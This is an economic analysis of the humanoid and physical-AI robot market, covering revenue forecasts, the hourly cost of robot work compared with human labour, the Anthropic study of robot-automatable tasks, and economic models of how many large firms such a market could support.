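At today's average price of about $29,600, the 750,000 humanoids IDC forecasts for 2030 would bring in about $22 billion, enough for two large companies. If the price halved and sales stayed the same, revenue would be about $11 billion, enough for one. Halving is plausible because Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to cost less than $17,000 in 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025.

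The last column below gives the largest number of companies that could each have $10 billion in sales if they split the market evenly and smaller makers sold nothing.

| Forecast | Price per robot | Revenue | Large companies, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2030 | $29,600 (today's average) | $22 billion | 2 |
| IDC, 2030 | $14,800 (half of today's) | $11 billion | 1 |
| Bank of America, 2030 | $29,600 (today's average) | $36 billion | 3 |
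| Interact Analysis, 2035 | $21,400 (implied) | $15 billion | 1 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2035 | $21,200 (implied) | $138 billion | 13 |
| Berg Insight, 2040 | $10,000 (assumed) | $260 billion | 26 |
| Berg Insight, 2040 | $21,300 (implied) | $554 billion | 55 |

None of the 2030 forecasts in this table comes close to $100 billion. IDC's 750,000 robots would have to sell for an average of about $133,000 to reach that, more than UBTECH charged for its full-size humanoids in 2025. For 2035, the answer depends on which forecaster is right, and Goldman's $138 billion would be enough only if companies shared it fairly evenly. Berg's forecast easily exceeds $100 billion even at $10,000 per robot, but it is for 2040 and assumes that the 63.7 per cent growth rate continues until then.

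Multiplying units by price may miss some revenue, since makers can also rent out robots or charge for software and repairs. 1X, a Norwegian start-up, rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, according to Lichtenberg. Over five years that is about $30,000, close to the average price of a humanoid today, so renting may affect the timing of the maker's revenue more than the amount. Service revenue on top of the purchase price would raise the total, as it has for Intuitive's surgical robots.

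### Revisions and past accuracy

Recent revisions have mostly been upward, some of them huge. Goldman Sachs first forecast a humanoid market of at least $6 billion in ten to fifteen years. In January 2024, Du and Isayama raised the figure for 2035 to $38 billion. Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) still implied about 1.4 million robots in 2035, since it forecast that Korean companies would have a 30 per cent share, or 412,000 units. Two months later the bank raised its forecast to 6.5 million robots and $138 billion, and its numbers were nearly the same in December. Its main forecast is now close to the $154 billion that it originally thought possible only if makers overcame every obstacle, from product design to public acceptance.

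Morgan Stanley has raised its 2026 forecast for China twice, from 14,000 robots to 28,000 and then, in June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) reports that the June revision also raised the 2030 forecast from 262,000 to 446,000. The 2026 figure rose by 79 per cent and the 2030 figure by 70 per cent, so Morgan Stanley now expects slightly slower growth after 2026 than it did before, but from a much higher starting point. The higher 2030 forecast is a weak reason to expect more robots in factories by then, because the robots that raised the starting point went mostly to laboratories, performances and data-collection centres.

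IDC raised its worldwide forecast for 2030 by about half in September, so its earlier forecast was around 500,000 units. It gave three reasons: makers can produce more, buyers are finding more uses, and consumers have started buying small humanoids, though these sales will add less to revenue than to unit counts.

A few of the short-range forecasts can already be compared with sales. Morgan Stanley originally forecast that 14,000 humanoids would be sold in China, but IDC had already counted over 19,000 sold there by the middle of the year. Goldman's forecast for 2025 was too high. According to Taibo, Goldman expected 20,000 humanoids worldwide, while counts for the year ranged from 13,000 to nearly 20,000.

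Some of the newest forecasts for 2026 now look too high. Goldman raised its figure from 51,000 to 75,000, and Bank of America expects 90,000. Based on Counterpoint's nine-month count, makers would have to ship about 37,000 in the fourth quarter to reach Goldman's new figure and 52,000 to reach Bank of America's. Even the lower number is more than twice their third-quarter total. Goldman's earlier forecast of 51,000 may turn out to be more accurate, although the Chinese industry totals are much higher, and by that count the year could still end close to 90,000.

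Forecasts for older kinds of robots have also been both too low and too high. In late 2021 the International Federation of Robotics expected factories to install 435,000 industrial robots that year, but its final count was about 517,000. In April 2019, by contrast, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla didn't start selling robotaxi rides until June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin. The federation was forecasting sales of a product that already worked, whereas Musk was also predicting when a new one would start to work. Humanoid forecasts for 2035 are more like Musk's, because factories and homes will buy millions of robots only if the robots become much more capable.

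The forecasters also have commercial interests. Du and Isayama's report includes Goldman's standard warning that the bank seeks business from companies it covers, which could affect its objectivity. Market-research firms sell their reports to companies in the industry or to investors considering it. These interests are a reason to trust orders and deliveries more than repeated upward revisions to forecasts, though they don't make a forecast wrong.

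### Why replaced wages are not revenue

Even a correct estimate of how much work robots will do isn't enough to predict what their makers will earn. Suppose a million warehouse workers are paid $40,000 a year each, and a robot that can do the same job costs its maker $10,000 a year to build and maintain. If only one company makes such a robot, it can charge nearly $40,000 a year. If several companies make equally good ones, they will undercut one another until the price is not far above $10,000. The robots would replace $40 billion a year in wages, but their makers would receive little more than $10 billion.

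The other $30 billion or so goes to the warehouses, or to shoppers if the warehouses compete by cutting their own prices. In Goldman's scenarios, carmakers that buy humanoids at $20,000 to $60,000 each could increase their gross margins by 1 to 6 per cent, or by less if they passed some of the savings on to customers. Goldman also estimates that automation of all kinds could save Amazon about $72 billion in service costs by 2030. That saving is not revenue for robot makers, and it is more than three times what IDC's 750,000 humanoids would bring in at today's average price.

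Competition may become intense early. CnTechPost reports that Morgan Stanley, after a research trip to Shenzhen, warned investors about excessive competition in the near term and manufacturing overcapacity in the long term. Unitree still has a gross margin of roughly 60 per cent on an average price of about $25,000, so it could cut prices a long way before selling robots below production cost.

Cheaper work can also create new demand. At $10,000 a year, a warehouse might use robots to check every shelf overnight or repack damaged boxes, jobs it would never have paid a person $40,000 to do. If customers used five million robots instead of one million, the makers would earn $50 billion, more than the wages the robots replaced. In this example, the number of robots has to grow more than fourfold to make up for the lower price. Whether robots can get that cheap depends on what an hour of their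 work costs after counting the time they spend broken, charging or waiting for a person to help.

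## Testing whether robots can compete with people on cost

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) attributes much of the gap to what each estimate includes. Roland Berger's $2 estimate covers energy, software, a network connection and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. The highest figures come from early industrial deployments, where robots did little work and needed a lot of human supervision. An employer choosing between a robot and a worker has to count all of these costs and measure how much work the robot does.

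### The cost of a unit of robot work

The calculation divides everything a robot costs in a year by its useful output in that year:

cost per unit of work = (purchase and installation ÷ years of life + upkeep + energy + human supervision) ÷ useful output per year

A convenient unit of output is the worker-hour, the work a person does in an hour. A robot that runs for 20 hours at half a person's speed produces 10 worker-hours. It produces none while it is charging, waiting or broken, but the owner still pays for it.

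Agility Robotics, the American maker of the Digit humanoid, published its own version of this calculation in a filing before a planned merger. Minevich reports that the company expects its next robot to cost roughly $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. That comes to $40 an hour if the robot works one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, and $20 an hour if it works two. Agility puts the full cost of a worker at $30 an hour, so its robot has to run about 2,700 hours a year to be cheaper.

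That comparison holds only if the robot gets as much done in an hour as a person. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At that speed, Agility's robot would have to run for more than 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours a day with no days off. The new model may well be faster than today's humanoids, but there is little operating experience to judge from. Agility's robots have logged a little over 65,000 hours in total at customers' sites, about as many as 33 full-time employees work in a year.

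### A robot arm compared with a worker

Robot arms provide better evidence on output. Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, taught arms to push connectors, keys and plugs into tight fits, often with less than a millimetre to spare. Their learning system had built-in knowledge of the robot's mechanics, contact forces and the stages of the task, and the arms succeeded at all 22 tasks. Systems that had less of this knowledge and relied more on trial and error averaged a 46 per cent success rate at best. The researchers then tried their method on four assembly jobs from real manufacturers. They projected from one arm's results that two arms running continuously would produce 150 to 200 per cent of a person's daily output, or 75 to 100 per cent each.

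At the lower figure, an arm that runs around the clock for 250 days a year produces 1,500 worker-hours, compared with 2,000 for a person who works eight hours on each of those days. Suppose the complete system costs $60,000 installed and lasts five years. Each year, upkeep costs a tenth of the purchase price and electricity costs $500. For every 24 hours the arm runs, a person spends one hour clearing jams or restarting it. Labour costs $30 an hour, as in Agility's filing.

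($12,000 + $6,000 + $500 + $7,500) ÷ 1,500 worker-hours = about $17.30 per worker-hour

The arm is therefore more than 40 per cent cheaper than the worker. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps supervision proportional to running time.

| Change | Cost per year | Worker-hours | Cost per worker-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $26,000 | 1,500 | $17.30 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $26,500 | 1,500 | $17.70 |
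| System costs $120,000 | $44,000 | 1,500 | $29.30 |
| Arm runs 12 hours a day | $22,000 | 750 | $29.30 |
| Arm runs 8 hours a day | $20,700 | 500 | $41.30 |
| 3 hours of help per 24 | $41,000 | 1,500 | $27.30 |
| 6 hours of help per 24 | $63,500 | 1,500 | $42.30 |
| Constant attention | $198,500 | 1,500 | $132.30 |

Halving the running time raises costs as much as doubling the price, because either change doubles the purchase and upkeep cost of each worker-hour. Supervision can raise costs much more. The arm remains cheaper than the worker until it needs about three and a half hours of help a day, so one person has to be able to look after about seven arms. With six hours of help a day, the arm would cost slightly more than the worker even if it were free and never needed repairs.

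How much help a robot needs depends on its reliability, and small differences matter because most jobs have many steps. The longest of the assembly jobs had 23. If a robot succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, it completes all 23 without a failure only 79 per cent of the time, so a person has to help on about one run in five. At 99.9 per cent per step, a person has to help on about one run in 44.

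Voigt and Haddadin repeated each full assembly job at least 50 times, which is enough to show that the arm can do the work but not how often it would break down over a year of continuous use. Their best estimate is more optimistic than the example, at up to four times a person's productivity per unit of labour cost.

### The Anthropic study of American jobs

The arm does one kind of work, so estimating how much of the economy robots could take over at a competitive cost requires repeating the comparison for thousands of tasks. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff did this in *What work can robots do?* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They define robots as autonomous machines that sense and act, which includes driverless vehicles and is close to the definition of physical AI used here.

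The study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. Claude assessed what each job involves, how long the tasks take, whether today's robots can do them and at what cost. Longer tasks and occupations that employ more people count for more in the results. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) lists the costs as purchase and installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, much as in the formula above. Claude compared their annual total with the cost of a person doing the same amount of work.

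Whether a robot can do a task depends on the setting, so the ratings have four levels. At the lowest level, robots can't do the task even in a highly controlled place. At the second, they can do it only in a place built around them, such as an assembly line. At the third, they can do it in a fairly orderly place that people also use, such as a warehouse. At the highest, they can do it in unpredictable surroundings, such as a street.

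최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that physical tasks take up 46 per cent of American working time and that robots can do 74 per cent of this physical work in at least one setting, which is 34 per cent of all working time. But robots cost no more than a person for only 0.3 per cent, so people are still cheaper for more than 99 per cent of the work that robots can do.

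A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and checks the finished joint. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to 최, probably partly because a machine that only positions parts or inspects joints would be idle for much of the day. By contrast, robots can do 97 per cent of a packer's work, and packing is one of the occupations where they can compete on cost.

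Low pay widens the gap. Anthropic finds that workers whose tasks robots can do tend to earn less than others, so replacing them would save less money. Robots' abilities are also growing slowly. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. The physical work they still can't do takes up about 12 per cent of all working time, so another decade at that pace would add only about two percentage points to the 34 per cent they can already do. By these estimates, lower costs could add far more to the market than new abilities.

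### How long costs would take to fall

Anthropic estimates that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent if robot prices keep falling at their past rate. 최 puts that rate at about 3 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, prices would fall by about 70 per cent over the 40 years (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30).

If robots were 20 per cent cheaper, the cost-competitive share would rise to only 0.8 per cent of working time. The table shows how long each reduction would take at different rates.

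| Annual fall in cost | Years to a 20% fall (0.8% of working time) | Years to a 70% fall (10% of working time) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 40 |
| 5% | 4 | 23 |
| 8% | 3 | 14 |
| 10% | 2 | 11 |
| 15% | 1 | 7 |

To reach 10 per cent around 2040 instead of the mid-2060s, costs would have to fall by about 8 per cent a year, nearly three times as fast as in the past. The study includes a scenario with faster progress, but 中村 points out that it keeps wages and job content fixed, so it is more a conditional calculation than a prediction of how quickly employers will adopt robots.

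Both assumptions probably make the estimated wait too long. If wages grew by 1 per cent a year after inflation while the cost of robot work fell by 3 per cent, robots would become 70 per cent cheaper relative to people in about 30 years instead of 40. Employers can also redesign jobs. A warehouse that switches to standard boxes gives its robots an easier task than the one Claude rated, and a factory may change a product so that nobody has to climb a ladder to weld it.

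The wait could also be longer because the 3 per cent trend is for the price of robots, which is only part of the cost of their work. If the arm in the example became 70 per cent cheaper to buy and maintain, the cost per worker-hour would fall by 48 per cent, because electricity and supervision would cost as much as before. Supervisors' wages would probably rise over the 40 years too. The full cost would fall by 70 per cent only if robots also needed much less supervision.

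### An index that leaves out costs

Another recent measure gives much less information about when robots will be worth buying. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, estimated how closely the abilities people use at work match what robots are meant to do. They used 78 documents to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and planning routes. A language model then rated how strongly each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, from manual dexterity to written comprehension. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, in the roles of four different experts, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

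An ability's total relatedness is the sum of its ratings across the 16 capabilities. An occupation's score is an average over all the abilities it uses:

exposure = sum of (relatedness × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

Importance is how much the ability matters in that occupation, and level is how much of it the work requires. If a job used only two equally weighted abilities, with relatedness scores of 10 and 2, it would score 6. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the average occupation scores zero. Pile-driver operators rank first among 774 occupations, sewing machine operators second, and university foreign-language teachers last.

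The sewing result shows the limits of this approach. Sewing matches robot capabilities well because it relies on hands and eyes, but robots still handle soft, stretchy cloth badly. Sartor and colleagues say the index describes what could become automatable if physical AI learns to generalise as its developers hope. They call it an upper bound because it leaves out present ability, cost, safety and regulation. A score of 2 doesn't mean robots could do twice as much of the job as a score of 1, and nobody can convert the scores into a share of working time or a number of robots.

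Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, by contrast, started from robots that have already been demonstrated. Both methods still show high exposure in driving and warehouse work, concentrated among people with lower pay and less education. But they measure different things, and estimating a market requires knowing about costs. Sartor and colleagues mention a similar earlier result for computer vision, where only a minority of the tasks that AI could do would have been worth automating at the costs of the time.

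### Whether AI could make costs fall faster

The best argument against the 40-year estimate is that it extends the price history of conventional machines. Sartor and colleagues note that deployment, integration and the skills needed to program and maintain these machines are major barriers compared with the price of the hardware. Physical AI is supposed to reduce all of these barriers, and Voigt and Haddadin provide some evidence that it can. Their robot arms learned each subtask in less than half an hour, and setting up a whole assembly job took between 15 minutes and two days.

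General-purpose AI models may also help. In Anthropic's Project Fetch experiment, some employees had Claude's help in operating a robot dog and others did not. In a later version, Claude could operate the dog largely by itself. But Anthropic says the models still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely, and the tests didn't cover low-level control of the robot's movements. It is already plausible that AI could make robots cheaper to program, but it is harder to build robots that rarely need a person to step in.

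How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose that $20,000 of the arm's $60,000 went on installation and programming, and that AI eliminated this cost along with all supervision. The cost per worker-hour would fall from $17.30 to about $9.70, or by 44 per cent. If the arm initially needed six hours of help a day, the same improvements would cut its cost from $42.30 to about $9.70, or by 77 per cent. A software update could then achieve a reduction that would take more than 40 years at the old rate of price decline. If robots become reliable enough, they could therefore become competitive quite suddenly at the tasks that need the most supervision today.

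Hardware may also get cheaper faster than it used to. Bank of America forecasts that the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid will cost less than half as much by 2030, which implies a fall of about 13 per cent a year. At that rate, costs would take between eight and nine years to fall by 70 per cent. But the forecast covers only parts, and the costs of a young product might be expected to drop quickly at first.

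RethinkX's *why should we think about robots doing tasks instead of jobs* goes much further and compares people today to working horses, which went from providing most road travel to a tiny fraction of it in fifteen years. The analogy is a fair warning that replacement can be fast once a machine is better and cheaper, but it doesn't help much in judging when robots will reach that point, which is the purpose of the cost estimates.

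### How far the ratings could be wrong

Claude based its ratings on documents and, 中村 notes, sometimes inferred a robot's ability from examples of similar tasks. Such examples may be a poor guide. Voigt and Haddadin collected results from leading robot models and found success rates above 99 per cent only on narrow, repeated tasks such as folding laundry. On household tasks in homes the robots had never seen, the rate was 56 per cent. A robot that fails almost half the time can technically do the task, but it would need someone beside it.

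Mistakes of this kind probably affect the 34 per cent more than the 0.3 per cent, because the cheapest tasks to automate tend to be ones like packing, for which companies already sell robots and have experience of their costs. Errors in the cost estimates, however, matter more for the 0.3 per cent. If robots are 20 per cent cheaper than Claude estimated, the correct share today is 0.8 per cent, more than twice as high. The correct share would already be 10 per cent only if Claude had overestimated costs more than threefold for every task. So the 0.3 per cent is imprecise, but a somewhat better estimate would still be close to 1 per cent.

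The percentage is also a share of only the work that people still do. Robots took over much of the welding of car bodies long ago, so those hours are no longer part of anyone's job. The estimates here exclude sales of machines for work that is already automated, which is one reason the industrial-robot market can be worth billions of dollars even though the percentage is so small.

### Lower wages and other reasons to buy

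The estimates are for the United States, where labour is expensive. If the same arm, at the same price, worked in a country where workers and supervisors both cost $7.50 an hour, its output would cost about $13.60 per worker-hour, nearly twice as much as a person's. The arm breaks even at a labour cost of about $15 an hour. Robot prices vary by country, which changes the break-even point, but a forecast that applies American savings to the global workforce will still be much too high.

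Some buyers don't need a robot to save them wages. A mine may pay extra to keep people out of a dangerous tunnel. A factory that can't find anyone for its night shift has to compare the cost of a robot with the cost of leaving the job unfilled. If the vacancy stops a line that earns $500 an hour, a robot that costs $100 an hour is worth buying. Intuitive's surgical robots are an even clearer example. Hospitals that buy them don't save a surgeon's salary, so a study of labour costs would leave out nearly all of that market.

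Regulation and people's preferences could keep robots out of some of the work for which they are already cheap enough. Anthropic names both among the barriers that remain even when the price is right. A patient may want a human nurse, for example.

### What 1 per cent of working time is worth

About 160 million people work in the United States, so 1 per cent of their working time equals the work of roughly 1.6 million people. If each earns $30 an hour, or $60,000 a year, that work costs employers about $96 billion a year.

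Robot makers would receive only part of that. In the arm example, the buyer pays $18,000 a year for the system and its upkeep, which is 40 per cent of the $45,000 the work would otherwise have cost. Some of the $18,000 would go to installers and repair firms. The table applies the same 40 per cent to each share of working time.

| Share of US working time | Cost of employing people | Spending on robots and upkeep |
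|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (competitive today) | $29 billion | $12 billion |
| 0.8% (costs 20% lower) | $77 billion | $31 billion |
| 1% | $96 billion | $38 billion |
| 10% (costs 70% lower) | $960 billion | $384 billion |

Even 1 per cent of American working time would support at most three companies with $10 billion in annual sales. The 10 per cent share would support dozens if employers used robots wherever they were cheaper and kept paying the same fraction of a worker's cost for them. That fraction could easily shrink, because the robots in that scenario cost 70 per cent less and competition would force makers to pass on much of the reduction.

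To reach the $100 billion minimum from this source alone, robots would need to do about 2.6 per cent of American work. The results for 20 and 70 per cent reductions suggest that costs would have to fall by between a third and a half. That would take 13 to 23 years at the historical rate of 3 per cent a year, or five to eight years at 8 per cent. Sales in other rich countries, or to buyers who want safety or precision more than savings, could bring the date forward.

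## Working out how many firms a market can hold

Dividing a market's size by $10 billion gives the maximum number of large companies it can hold. Humanoids might bring in $22 billion by 2030, which would allow two at most. The true number is usually lower because firms seldom have equal shares. It also depends on how much each firm must spend to be in the business and how far competition pushes prices down.

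### Unequal shares

Suppose ten firms split a $100 billion market. In the table's second row, each firm sells 80 per cent as much as the firm ranked above it, and in the third row, half as much.

| Split among ten firms | Largest firm | Smallest firm | Firms with at least $10 billion | Market needed for all ten to reach $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10 billion | $10 billion | 10 | $100 billion |
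| Each 80% of the one above | $22.4 billion | $3 billion | 4 | about $330 billion |
| Each half of the one above | $50 billion | $0.1 billion | 3 | about $10.2 trillion |

If ten firms share a $100 billion market and each is half the size of the one above it, the top three have about $50 billion, $25 billion and $12.5 billion, and the fourth has about $6 billion. The smallest firm's share is 1 in 1,023, so the market would have to exceed $10 trillion for that firm to be large. Even Morgan Stanley's forecast for humanoids in 2050 is lower, at $7.5 trillion.

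If revenue were divided in the same proportions as Counterpoint's unit shares for the first half of 2026, a $100 billion humanoid market would have only two large companies, AgiBot and Unitree. Galbot, in third place, would have about half the revenue needed to count as large.

### How fixed costs limit entry

A robot maker has to pay for research, model training and factories whether it sells ten robots or a million. These fixed costs limit the number of firms, because each new rival takes some of the sales that pay for them. A standard model, which goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot in 1838, shows how strong the limit is. It uses these symbols:

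- S is what buyers spend in total in a year, which stays the same whatever the price.
- F is each firm's fixed cost for the same year.
- N is the number of firms, which are identical and sell the same product.
- Q is the number of units they sell altogether, so each firm sells Q/N.
- P is the price, which equals S/Q.
- c is the cost of making one more unit, which is the same at any scale.

Each firm chooses how many units to make, taking its rivals' output as given. An extra unit brings in P and costs c, but it also lowers the price slightly. Because total spending is fixed, one more unit cuts the price by about P/Q. The firm loses that amount on each of the Q/N units it already sells, a loss of P/N. It therefore stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

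P − c = P/N

The left side is the firm's margin on each unit. Multiplying it by the firm's sales gives its profit before fixed costs:

(P/N) × (Q/N) = PQ/N² = S/N²

New firms enter as long as they can cover F. Entry stops when S/N² = F, which gives the number of firms:

N = √(S/F)

*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives the same formula. The formula has a square root because an extra firm both takes sales from the others and lowers their margin on the sales they keep. A market therefore has to become four times as large to hold twice as many firms. The formula applies only to markets with at least two firms, because a monopolist facing fixed total spending would sell almost nothing at an enormous price.

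S and F must cover the same period. If a company spends $4 billion every five years on research, training and factories, and its investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, F is about $1.06 billion a year. Comparing one year's sales with the whole $4 billion would understate the number of firms the market can hold by about half.

The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Spending (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | Firms (N) | Revenue per firm | Simple ceiling |
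|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | $1 billion | 4.7 | $4.7 billion | 2 |
| $500 billion | $1 billion | 22.4 | $22.4 billion | 50 |
| $500 billion | $20 billion | 5 | $100 billion | 50 |

In the first case, which uses the 2030 estimate for humanoids, the market holds about five firms, none of them large. The exact number is four, because a fifth would leave each firm with $880 million to cover $1 billion in fixed costs. The second case easily passes the test, with 22 large companies. The third has the same spending but only five companies, each ten times the size needed to count as large. It doesn't support many large companies, though someone who looked only at the size of the firms might think it did.

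Revenue per firm in this model is √(S × F), so higher fixed costs make firms fewer but bigger. A $100 billion market holds ten firms with $10 billion each only if F is exactly $1 billion. If F is $4 billion, the same market holds five firms with $20 billion each. If F is $250 million, it holds 20 firms with $5 billion each, and none is large. At either of these fixed costs, spending would have to reach $400 billion before the market had ten large companies. Low entry costs can therefore prevent a market from passing the test, although some of the small firms would probably merge.

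*Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) also covers markets where some firms have lower costs than others. Suppose a leader finds a cheaper way to make the same product while small firms are entering and just breaking even. In the model, the leader grows entirely at the expense of those small firms, some of which leave, and other established firms sell as much as before. The leader's growth therefore need not reduce the number of large companies as long as some of the small firms remain.

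### Tougher price competition

The square-root formula assumes one particular kind of competition. With S at $100 billion and F at $1 billion, it gives ten firms. If firms instead kept prices high enough to earn 30 per cent of revenue before fixed costs, they would have $30 billion to cover those costs, enough for 30 firms with $3.3 billion in sales each. At the other extreme, two firms with identical products might undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of making one more unit. Neither could then pay its fixed costs, so only one would survive. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) point out in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* that pure price competition would produce a monopoly in their model for this reason.

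A 1956 British law provided a test of this effect. In the 1950s, agreements that restricted competition covered nearly half of British manufacturing, and many fixed prices. The law led most of these cartels to break up from 1959 onwards. *Price Competition and Market Structure* (Symeonidis, 1999) compared the affected industries with others that had no significant agreements, using data from 1958 to 1977. Tougher competition raised the combined share of the five largest firms by about six percentage points in industries where technology set the fixed costs. The effect seemed no weaker where firms spent heavily on research or advertising.

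Six points is a modest change, but the direction matters for humanoids. A small number of makers might mean that they competed hard and many failed to cover their costs. It could also mean that barriers kept rivals out, so prices and margins are needed to tell the two apart.

### Differences between products

A firm whose product differs from its rivals' can charge a little more without losing all its customers, which makes room for more firms. How many more depends on how the products differ. In one of Polo's models, every buyer has somewhat different tastes and each new product finds some buyers who prefer it. Margins never fall to zero, however many firms there are, and the number of firms grows almost in proportion to the number of buyers. In another, products are arranged around a circle and each competes only with its neighbours. New firms push margins down quickly, so the number of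 firms grows with the cube root of the number of buyers.

If the number of buyers in a ten-firm market grew eightfold and fixed costs stayed the same, the market would hold 73 firms in the first model, 20 in the second and 28 under the square-root formula. Forecasters who agree on a market's size could therefore still disagree widely about how many firms it will hold.

Bresnahan and Reiss tested how fast the number of firms grows with the size of the market. They studied 202 small, isolated American towns and estimated how many people it takes to support one, two, three, four and five doctors, dentists, chemists, plumbers or tyre dealers. The number of people needed per firm would stay the same if competition stayed equally tough as firms entered, and would rise if each entrant cut margins.

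Most of the rise in the population needed per firm came with the second and third firms. When the researchers assumed equal fixed costs within each trade, going from three firms to four raised the population needed per firm by at most 16 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent predicted by the square-root formula. Going from four firms to five raised it by between 1 and 11 per cent, compared with a predicted 25. Margins in these trades seem to fall quickly at first and then level off, so after the first few firms, a growing town adds more roughly in proportion to its population.

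Small-town dentists are a distant comparison for robot makers, but the worked cases would change a lot if robot makers' margins also levelled off. A firm breaks even when its revenue equals its fixed cost, F, divided by its margin. If margins settled at 20 per cent of revenue and F were $1 billion, each firm would need $5 billion in sales to break even. A $500 billion market could then hold 100 firms, though none would be large. If F were $2 billion, each firm would need $10 billion in sales, and the market could hold 50.

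### When fixed costs grow with the market

In every case so far, F doesn't change as the market grows. The economist John Sutton (2007), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, asked what happens when firms can choose to spend more on sunk costs, which they can't get back if they leave the market.

Technology sets some of these costs. If a factory has to be a certain size to be efficient, every firm must pay for one, and a larger market has room for more firms. But firms also choose to spend on research or advertising to win buyers. In a larger market the same improvement wins more sales, so each firm has a reason to spend more, and its rivals have to respond. The extra revenue can then go to research and advertising instead of supporting more firms.

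Concentration persists under two main conditions. The spending must make many buyers prefer the product or cut its unit cost, and better quality must come mostly from fixed spending, with little added cost per unit. The company with the better product can then match a cheap rival's price and take most of its customers. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2002) uses restaurants to explain what happens when the second condition fails. A good French restaurant pays more for ingredients and staff with each meal, so it can't drive McDonald's out of business even if it sells its food at cost.

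Polo gives a simple version of the theory, adapted from the economist Richard Schmalensee. The price is fixed, and each firm chooses how much to spend on advertising. The same mathematics would apply to research that attracts buyers. Each firm's market share depends on its own spending, A, compared with everyone else's:

firm's share = A^γ ÷ (sum of A^γ for all firms)

The number γ measures how strongly buyers respond. If γ is 1, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival sells twice as much. If γ is 1.25, it sells about 2.4 times as much. Let G be the profit that all firms make together before advertising and fixed costs. With N equal firms, each one does best by spending:

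A = γG(N − 1)/N²

Entry continues until a firm's share of G, which is G/N, only just covers A and F. Substituting for A gives:

(1 − γ)/N + γ/N² = F/G

As the market grows, F/G shrinks towards zero, and N can grow without limit if γ is 1 or less. If γ is above 1, N never exceeds γ/(γ − 1). The table shows solutions for F = $1 billion.

| Profit before advertising and fixed costs (G) | Firms if spending has no effect (γ = 0) | Firms if γ = 1 | Firms if γ = 1.25 | Advertising per firm if γ = 1.25 |
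|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 | $3 billion |
| $100 billion | 100 | 10 | 4.3 | $22 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1,000 | 32 | 4.9 | $203 billion |

When γ is 1.25, a hundredfold increase in the market's profits less than doubles the number of firms, which can never exceed five. Nearly all the extra money goes into advertising. The limit is ten or more only if γ is at most about 1.11, which means that a firm spending twice as much as a rival can sell at most 2.16 times as much. The model leaves out price cuts and differences in taste, so it can't give a real threshold for robots. But it shows that a small change in how buyers respond to spending can affect the number of firms more than a huge change in market size.

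In Ford and Stern's version, firms spend nothing extra on quality until the market reaches a critical size. The square-root formula applies up to that size, and beyond it the number of firms slowly falls. The number of firms peaks at just over three in their numerical example. Buyers still gain as the market grows, because quality generally rises faster than price.

Sutton's theory gives a minimum level of concentration, so a market can be more concentrated, with fewer firms, without contradicting it. Symeonidis explains that this can happen when one firm runs several factories or sells several versions of a product, or when something blocks new entrants.

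### Evidence for and against Sutton's theory

Sutton examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) tested his predictions across more industries and found support for most of them. Markets where technology sets the sunk costs had lower minimum concentration than other markets, and that minimum fell faster as the markets grew. Symeonidis found that larger British industries tended to be less concentrated, except where research or advertising spending was high.

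Countries and industries differ in many ways besides market size, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Berry and Waldfogel reduced this problem by comparing American cities. Most of the cost of better journalism is fixed, because a newspaper pays its reporters the same however many copies it sells, whereas a restaurant pays for better food with every meal. Sutton's theory therefore predicts that bigger cities will have many more restaurants but not many more newspapers, and that their newspapers will be better.

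Their estimates imply that a city with twice the population has almost exactly twice as many restaurants but only about 43 per cent more daily newspapers. Many of the extra papers are small suburban ones. After adjusting for unequal market shares, the effective number of newspapers rises by about 17 per cent. Even among the largest tenth of metropolitan areas, the median newspaper HHI was around 5,000, the same as in a market split equally between two firms. Papers in bigger cities had more pages and more journalists, and won more Pulitzer Prizes per journalist.

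Supermarkets are a less obvious example of a similar pattern. In *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?*, Ellickson divided nearly all of the United States into 51 markets and found that four to six firms took most of the sales in each, regardless of its size. Bigger markets had more firms, but the extra ones were small chains with lower-quality shops. If robotics followed a similar pattern, it could have hundreds of companies but fewer than the ten large ones the test requires.

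Markets with high sunk costs don't always have few firms. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* (Lieberman, 2022) examined 31 chemical products and found that, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry, those with higher sunk costs relative to running costs had more producers. A likely reason is that sunk costs discourage exit as well as entry. A company that can't resell its plant may keep running it as long as sales cover the running costs, even if they will never repay the original investment.

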